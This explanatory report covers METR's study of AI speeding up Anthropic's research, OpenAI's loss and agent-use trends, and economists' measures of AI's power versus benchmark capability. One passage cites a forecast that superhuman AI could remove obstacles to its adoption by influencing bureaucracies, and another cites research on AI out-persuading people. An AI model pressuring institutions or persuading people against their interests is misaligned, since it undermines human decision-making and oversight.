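Public models show progress only after a delay, because companies train and test new models before releasing them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing and training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its report on 5 November, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

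METR measured the speed-up with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

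How much growth appears to have accelerated depends largely on whether unreleased models are counted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single large step with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. An earlier Anthropic calculation showed the same pattern, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the company's previous trend and Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, only 1 point above it.

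METR based its overall judgement on other evidence as well as the AECI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some members of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research tends to become harder and progress had depended on growth in computing, so its conclusion is less likely to be the result of confirmation bias.

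Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing material includes estimates of how much training had sped up, a breakdown of progress into computing, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

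METR's independence makes up for some of this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, its host, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

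### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

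Employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster worker does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

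*My picture of the present in AI* gave an earlier and lower estimate, that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It explains that overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the work that goes into better algorithms, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms also provide only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

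Given those shares, the doubling of total progress in METR's result would require algorithms to improve 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as before, if larger training runs and extra data kept contributing at their old pace. The people interviewed said that AI still helped mainly as an assistant and was not making the most important contributions on its own. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

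### Other explanations for Anthropic's pace

METR's result covers only well-specified tasks. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. These are also the tasks on which AI can most easily help researchers, since it can try many ideas and keep the ones that pass. But METR also found signs that growth in the AECI sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

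The summary also mentions that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* made this point about Anthropic's revenue, which it said might grow more slowly now that the company had caught up with OpenAI.

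Scores on the public ECI give a rough check on both ideas. Anthropic held the record in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, fell about 3 points behind by October 2025, and led again in November 2026.

| | February 2024 | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 126.5 | 146.9 | 174 | 13 points a year | 24 points a year | 1.9 |
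| Best model from any company | 126.5 | 150.3 | 174 | 15 points a year | 22 points a year | 1.5 |

Anthropic's speed-up is larger than that of the frontier as a whole because falling behind lowered its earlier pace and catching up raised its later one. But the frontier also sped up, and the gap that Anthropic closed was small compared with the 27 points it gained. The ratios are approximate, because they depend on single models at each end and the November score comes from a later fit of the index. But the calculation gives the same speed-up for Anthropic as METR's, without using any unreleased models. Fable 5.2, which thezvi's comparison of public models did not include, accounts for much of the difference.

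The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano say growth in inputs could explain an acceleration. A company that hires more researchers, buys more computing for experiments and pays for more training data can improve its models faster even if each researcher and chip achieves no more than before. Xataka mentions hiring as one possible cause of Anthropic's speed-up. Todd thought Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company couldn't keep repeating.

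METR's finding about training compute counts against part of this account, but training compute is only one input. The published report doesn't show how much the others contributed, because Anthropic redacted the breakdown. The two explanations also overlap, since a company that spends millions on AI agents for its researchers is buying an input, much as if it had hired more staff. The distinction matters most for future growth, because growth that comes from spending slows when the money runs short, while AI that makes research more productive can help produce better AI, which makes research more productive again.

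### The fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. Changes in benchmarks can't explain this, because the company has measured it on the same sample of code since GPT-3.5.

The faster fall in loss is more impressive because one would expect the loss to fall more slowly as it nears its floor. The best reason to doubt that the whole fall represents better prediction in general is still Ord's suspicion that recent models were trained on more code.

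Pachocki gives a different explanation from METR's. In a footnote to his OpenAI post, he attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different companies and different quantities. METR's measure includes everything that happens after pretraining, where AI assistance may have helped more. But Pachocki's account is a reason not to assume that any sudden improvement in 2026 must come from AI improving itself.

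The loss is also evidence that the accelerations of 2024 and 2026, if both are real, had different causes. It barely changed from 2023 to 2025, so the first acceleration must have come mainly from reasoning and reinforcement learning. In 2026, prediction began to improve much faster. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. This is a forecast by analogy, and he notes that research on training relies more on experiments than mathematics does. AI can suggest experiments quickly, but running them still requires computing power.

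| Trend | Scale | Finding | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public models, 2024 | ECI points | Growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year | Newer tests are steeper and favour reasoning models |
| Length of tasks, 2024 | Logarithm of human working time | Growth rose from about threefold to tenfold a year | METR joined two kinds of task, and the growth in reinforcement learning may be temporary |
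| Mathematics, 2024 | Index of several mathematics tests | Growth sped up when reasoning models arrived | Newer tests are steeper than the one older test |
| Unusual machine-learning tasks | WeirdML index | No acceleration | Too little data from before reasoning models to detect one |
| Best public models, November 2026 | ECI points | 174, against a projected 168 | Ordinary scatter around the earlier trend |
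| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | AECI points | Growth 1.9 times as fast as before | A slow earlier period, followed by catching up and faster growth in inputs |
| OpenAI's base models since February 2026 | Loss on OpenAI's own code | A fall about seven times as fast as before | More emphasis on code in training |

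## Measuring the power of a general-purpose technology

The trends above describe AI's capability, but not its power as a technology. Economists who study the power of technologies such as steam, electricity and computers usually begin with the idea of a general-purpose technology. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave it three criteria: people use the technology across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts inventions in the fields that use it.

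### AI against the criteria

AI is already widely used, but most of that use is shallow. Bengio and colleagues put the number of users at almost a billion in early 2026. Some professions adopted AI very fast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, a group that expects rapid AI progress, cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Companies are further behind. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

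Continued improvement is the easiest criterion to confirm. Economists often measure it by falling prices, which doesn't require a scale of capability. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic, 2005) found that, by this measure, information technology improved much faster than electricity had. Yet productivity growth slowed at the start of both eras, and it slowed more in the information technology era. Rapid improvement is therefore a poor guide to how soon a technology will raise productivity.

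Inventions in other fields are harder to judge. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI appears to meet all three criteria. They count coding assistants and search tools among the products that AI has made possible, but these come from the software industry itself. A later guide to AI as Normal Technology, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a better example. OpenAI's engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. The recent results in mathematics also count. So far there are few examples of AI leading a whole industry to reorganise its work, the kind of change that eventually made electricity so valuable to factories.

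The criteria for a general-purpose technology don't measure how powerful a technology is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, but few people consider them a general-purpose technology.

### Why electric motors took forty years

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Their share did not pass half until around the early 1920s, when electrification began to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably.

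The delay came mostly from the factories. Rinehart (2026) explains in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that owners had designed them around large central engines that drove the machinery through belts. The engine turned a long shaft, usually near the ceiling, and a belt ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where a belt from the shaft could reach them, and the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was working.

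Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafts. But an owner with a sound building and working shafts had little reason to scrap them, so much of the change waited until the old factories wore out.

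Productivity can even fall during such a change. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to redesign its operations. Total hours stay the same, but output and measured productivity both drop by 5%. If the five later return to their old jobs and the new design raises everyone's output by 20%, productivity ends up 20% above its original level. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the New York Federal Reserve, applies it to AI.

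Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of a J-curve among American firms. According to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he said in July 2026 that some firms had hired many people to work out how to use AI but had no results yet, so their productivity had fallen. He said most firms had not really begun to use AI at scale, while perhaps 10% had learned to use it well and had gained a lot.

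Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that AI may spread faster than electric motors did because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. But Jovanovic found that American industry adopted computers and other information technology more slowly, and less evenly across sectors, than it adopted electricity.

### Whether capability brings power with it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They consider this distinction essential, and the history of electricity supports it. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, mainly because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

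Suppose a model can schedule a hospital's operations better than the staff do. It can do this as soon as training ends, but nothing in the hospital has changed yet. A company has to build a product around the model, the staff have to learn when to trust it, and the hospital may have to change its rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan expect delays at every stage. Their guide cites air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious and enormous costs. Because such obstacles lie outside the AI system, Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect AI to overcome them by improving its own design.

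AI Futures Project replies that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive users rather than the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years approving a prediction tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so the group expects AI to speed up AI research until the research produces systems far more capable than people. Those systems could help remove the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing bureaucracies.

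The dispute is largely about whether the outside obstacles stay in place as capability grows. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can draft a new workflow, rewrite the software and help prepare an application to a regulator. Some of the delays that held back electricity should therefore shrink as AI improves. Others won't shrink much, because some trials have to follow patients for five years and the owner of a sound building still has a reason to keep it. The delay will probably be shorter for software and office work than it was for motors, but it may be similar for medicine, construction and manufacturing.

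Persuasion matters here because many of the obstacles are people whose agreement is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so this result doesn't directly refute the prediction, but it makes it harder to assume that more capable AI can't weaken people's resistance.

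Slow adoption also wouldn't prove that AI resembles earlier technologies, because a technology unlike any before it could still take decades to spread. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens criticises Kapoor and Narayanan for inferring this resemblance from gradual effects.

### Two ways to size a technology

Economists can estimate what people would lose if a technology did not exist. The loss depends on the next best alternative. In 1964 Robert Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without railways, moving its goods by wagon, river and canal, and estimated a loss of less than 5% of national output. Railways were very important, but these alternatives were better than most people had assumed.

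The loss from removing a technology also grows as people depend on it more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and trade could not function. If AI chatbots and agents vanished tomorrow, most workers could return to the methods they used in 2022. Fewer will be able to once firms have reorganised around AI and dismissed or retrained the people who knew the old methods, so AI's importance by this test could grow even if the models stopped improving.

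The other approach estimates the gain from a cost saving:

productivity gain ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

Suppose AI affects 10% of an economy's costs and cuts them by 30%. Total costs then fall by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. An economy that spent $100 on production can now make the same output for $97, so $100 buys about 3.1% more. Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, output could rise by only about 11%, because the other $90 of costs would remain. AI therefore has to affect a large share of costs to have a very large effect, however good it is at each task.

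The rule, which economists call Hulten's theorem, works best for small changes. If electricity accounts for 2% of costs, a 10% rise in its price costs the economy about 0.2%. Losing electricity altogether would cost far more than 2%, because most other work would stop too. The rule also leaves out products that nobody could make before, since they have no earlier cost to reduce. It is useful for estimating how much AI will add to the economy over the next few years, but it can't show whether AI matters more than electricity.

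### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

The best-known application of the rule to AI is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work done in the United States, and that using it would be worthwhile within ten years for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving on these tasks at 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI.

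The main criticism of Acemoglu's estimate is that it mostly holds AI's abilities and price at the level of the early 2020s. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling each of the share of work that AI can affect, the share worth automating and the cost saving would raise the gain eightfold, to about 5.3%. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same approach using their own reading of the evidence and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

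Furman's forecast from July 2026 is higher still. He expects American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, to grow by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. If AI accounts for the whole extra percentage point, an hour of work would produce about 10% more after ten years than it would without AI. Under the cost-share rule, that gain would require a 30% saving on a third of all costs. Furman's forecast is only roughly comparable with Acemoglu's estimate, because Acemoglu measured the gain from using labour and equipment better, while output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Furman doesn't expect the growth of 10% a year that he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

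### What the economy shows so far

The number of people who use AI is weak evidence of how much they use it. According to a study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which matches the cost-share rule if AI saves a quarter of the time on the work it assists. AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The figures are also more than two years old, and both use and capability have grown considerably since.

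Revenue is a more current measure. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That equals about 0.3% of American output, although many of their customers are in other countries. Revenue is evidence of use because customers have to think a product is worth its price. But it excludes any benefit beyond the price and includes spending by firms that are still experimenting.

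Productivity would be better evidence of how powerful AI is in use, but economists disagree about what it shows. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that American labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6% growth a year since. Furman calculates average growth of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that in total, or around a thirtieth of the cumulative rise.

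In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports a more optimistic view from February, after productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told 冯 that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using labour and equipment more efficiently, and that efficiency had fallen in 2026. The small contribution Furman describes fits better with light use by most firms than a general lift-off would.

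AI has a clearer effect on spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate in November that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the estimated effect was about 0.6%, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The figures measure the effect of building data centres and of people feeling richer, so a data centre would have much the same effect during construction even if nobody ever used it.

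The AI investment boom adds little to American output for its size because so much of the equipment is imported. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* explains that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and that American companies manufacture much of it in Asia. If a $100 million data centre contains $75 million of imported equipment, only $25 million counts towards American output. Economists at Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution to American growth in 2025 at "basically zero", while some other economists had credited it with as much as 92%.

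Investment mainly shows what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice as much in 2026. In their model, spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion.

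The number of agents that existing chips can run is a measure of AI's potential. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and it expects growth to slow. The added capacity would let companies run far more agents even if no agent became more capable. But the estimate doesn't show whether customers have useful work for those agents, or whether the chips are being used to run agents.

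| Measure | Figure | Date | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Almost a billion | Early 2026 | Wide use, at unknown intensity |
| American working hours assisted by AI | 0.5% to 3.5% | August 2024 | Power in use, but out of date |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion a year | July 2026 | Use that customers value |
| AI's contribution to American productivity | About 0.5 points in total since 2019 | July 2026 | Power in use |
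| Effect of data centres on American output | About 0.3% | November 2026 | Investment |
| Capital spending by five technology firms | $380 billion | 2025 | Investment and expectations |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold growth in a year | Mid-2026 | Potential |

### Grades of transformative AI

The claim that AI will be more important than electricity goes beyond calling it a general-purpose technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". To make such claims easier to discuss, they define three grades of transformative AI. All three require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has. The grades differ in how much of society changes and how extreme the change is.

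| Grade | Change it could bring | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | A radical change in measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

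The definitions refer to the potential for change, so a technology can qualify before its effects appear. This helps with planning, but it makes a grade hard to confirm or refute. Requiring evidence that the change has happened is a stricter test.

Evidence that AI is narrowly transformative would be a field that could no longer go back to working without it, even if people wanted to. Cybersecurity is a strong candidate. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model that finds software flaws, so no government could reliably take that ability away from attackers, and defenders have to plan for it permanently. Programming has changed at least as much, but a company could still write software without AI, though more slowly.

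Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest a pervasive rise in productivity as a sign of the middle grade. Convincing evidence would be productivity growth that stays above its earlier average for years, across most sectors, with the largest gains where firms use AI most. The United States has not reached that point, since its recent growth of 2.1% a year is still below the average for 1947 to 2007. Furman forecasts 2.5%, which would be slightly above that average. If AI caused the increase, that would suggest AI is the same kind of technology as electricity.

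Radically transformative AI would have to change the long-run trend. Output per hour doubles in about 33 years at 2.1% annual growth, and would double in about seven at the 10% that Furman considers unrealistic. Sustained growth at that higher rate would be strong evidence for the highest grade, as would an equally sharp break in health or life expectancy. Nothing in the economic data so far resembles this. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that radical change might come without the lesser grades appearing first, in which case it could follow today's modest productivity figures without warning.

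## How growth in capability relates to growth in power

People who go from a steep capability chart to a claim about AI's effect on the world usually rely on an argument with four premises, most of which they leave unstated:

1. Measured capability grows at some rate.
2. The tests represent the work that matters.
3. Usefulness rises in step with capability.
4. The rest of the job does not hold the gain back.

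Some people measure how fast AI capability grows and conclude that AI's power grows at about the same rate. Even if they measured capability growth correctly, the conclusion fails if any of their other premises is wrong. Their estimate of growth in power can be too high, but it can also be too low, because a small gain in capability sometimes makes a useless system useful.

### Whether the tests represent the work

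Most benchmark tasks are clearly defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee points out that in real workplaces tasks depend on one another, goals change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. It is unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement.

According to METR (2026), the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't correlate with the model's success rate. This is surprising because a job's price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs, and Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, doesn't know the reason. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can take on better-paid work.

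Passing a test is also different from finishing a job. According to a March note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many code changes that pass the automatic checks in SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, would not be merged into their projects' main code.

OpenAI has more direct evidence, because its researchers give agents real work every day. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%. The table adds results by kind of work, taken from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broader categories may include some of the narrower ones.

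| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average depends heavily on which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit them, but understates it if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length.

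The measurements are also rough. OpenAI said in its September report that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and that tasks with uncertain outcomes didn't count. The human working times were estimates, whereas METR times people doing its tasks.

Even so, the success rates are far below what the benchmarks suggest. METR's formula, with its typical slope, predicts that a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of about that length.

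The rates of growth are much closer than the levels of ability. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it nearly quadruples in seven months, and by the same formula the odds of success on any given task rise 3.2-fold. From March to October, the odds of success at OpenAI rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's benchmark therefore seems to greatly overstate how much AI can do unaided inside a company, but not how fast it is improving there. Changes in delegation could explain some of this agreement.

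### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* draws a harsher conclusion from company data. It finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100.

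Naam raised the 16-minute figure above what OpenAI's data give directly, to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks set by researchers and for faults in the agents' tools. Such adjustments matter a great deal at 80%. If one task in ten is impossible as written, a model must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Assuming METR's typical slope, the impossible tasks would cut the model's 80% horizon by more than half and its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If one task in five were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%.

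Naam attributes part of the gap to a difference of up to tenfold between METR's testers and experts in a particular field. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its systems well, and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to factors of about three and four.

The projections also go beyond what METR measured, because they convert ECI scores into horizons, counting every five points as a doubling. The longest 80% horizon in METR's own data, as Naam presents them, is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI instead of 33 times, though Mythos is an older model. ErnestScribbler also found a possible 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons, which could make the gap smaller or larger than it looks.

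The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold difference between newcomers and experts could account for most of that gap.

Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. This could be true even though the odds of success on longer tasks rose at about the expected rate. Unclear instructions and broken tools cause failures on both short and long tasks, and better models don't necessarily prevent them. As models improve, these failures make up a larger share of those that remain, and they hold back the 80% horizon in particular.

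Short horizons also don't prevent AI from speeding up research, since people can direct agents through many short tasks. As thezvi emphasises, METR found signs of this at Anthropic. Naam is right that employers shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can leave to AI unsupervised, but his figures are much weaker evidence about how fast AI is becoming more useful.

### Tests made from paid work

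Designers can make tests more representative by building them from paid work, but the results then depend on how much of the job the tests include. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

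A month later the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects included architecture, animation and game development, and had taken the freelancers more than 6,000 hours in total. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Models have improved greatly since then, so neither score describes current AI. But the scores came out within weeks of each other, and they differ by much more than one model usually differs from the next. GDPval gave the model a well-specified piece of work and its source files. The Remote Labor Index required a complete project, often with several kinds of files that had to fit together, and one serious fault could make the whole project unacceptable to a client. A model that does half of the pieces well may therefore finish very few projects.

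Even a test made from paid work can't provide a long record if its designers keep changing it. According to thezvi, the tests OpenAI used to present GPT-6.2 Astra included an internal second version of GDPval. A score on that version can't simply extend a trend that began on the old one.

### When a small gain changes how people work

People hand over a task when doing so saves them time, which depends on the cost of instructing the agent and checking its work as well as on its success rate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Giving instructions and checking the result takes one hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task alone. The expected time in hours is

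1 + (1 − p) × 3

where p is the agent's success rate. In the table, the costs are invented, but 23% and 46% are OpenAI's success rates for March and October.

| Success rate | Expected time with the agent | Compared with three hours alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 hours | 0.9 hours lost |
| 23% | 3.3 hours | 0.3 hours lost |
| 46% | 2.6 hours | 0.4 hours saved |
| 79% | 1.6 hours | 1.4 hours saved |
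| 100% | 1 hour | 2 hours saved |

The agent becomes worthwhile once it succeeds more than a third of the time. The rise from 5% to 23% is large on a benchmark, but this researcher has no reason to use the agent until the next rise, from 23% to 46%. If instructing and checking took only ten minutes, the agent would already be worthwhile at about 6%. A steady improvement in one model can therefore change different people's work at very different times. The example of 20-step jobs showed a similar delay, since a model could hardly complete them until it was very reliable on single steps.

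Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median had risen to more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and by October to $2,400. In October, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May.

Capability rose much more evenly than use. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 7 points in five months. No sharp break in the index matches the jump in use.

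The researchers also seem to value the agents highly, which use alone doesn't show, since an agent can run all night and produce nothing worth keeping. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI separately asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a different question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, so they are better evidence of strong enthusiasm than of the size of the benefit.

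### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR has tested usefulness more directly in trials where it randomly decided whether a programmer could use AI on each task, then compared working times. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI. Coding benchmark scores were rising quickly at the time, so greater capability didn't guarantee that these developers would work faster.

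That result is now out of date. In its 2026 update, METR reported evidence that newer models speed developers up meaningfully. It also concluded that its method had become unreliable, largely because developers now expected AI to help.

Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because the trial might have required them to work without it. Withholding these tasks can hide much of the speed-up. Suppose, for example, that every task takes four hours without AI, and that AI cuts half of them to one hour and doesn't change the rest. The average falls to 2.5 hours, so developers work 1.6 times as fast. If they withhold four out of every five tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining tasks is 3.5 hours, and the trial would measure a speed-up of only 1.14 times.

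Developers also began running several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Someone who used to finish one task in two hours might now run three at once and finish them in three hours. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer completes twice as many per hour. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested, and it has been looking at other ways to measure it, such as analysing records of what coding agents did.

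### When a large gain changes little

A user may also already have all the capability they need. Someone who wants help with routine letters gains nothing from a model that proves harder theorems, and loses time if the new model misreads the request. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and that most of the feedback he saw was negative despite its excellent scores. The model is very useful to people who can specify a problem exactly, so it may be a large improvement for mathematicians even if it is a step backwards for office managers.

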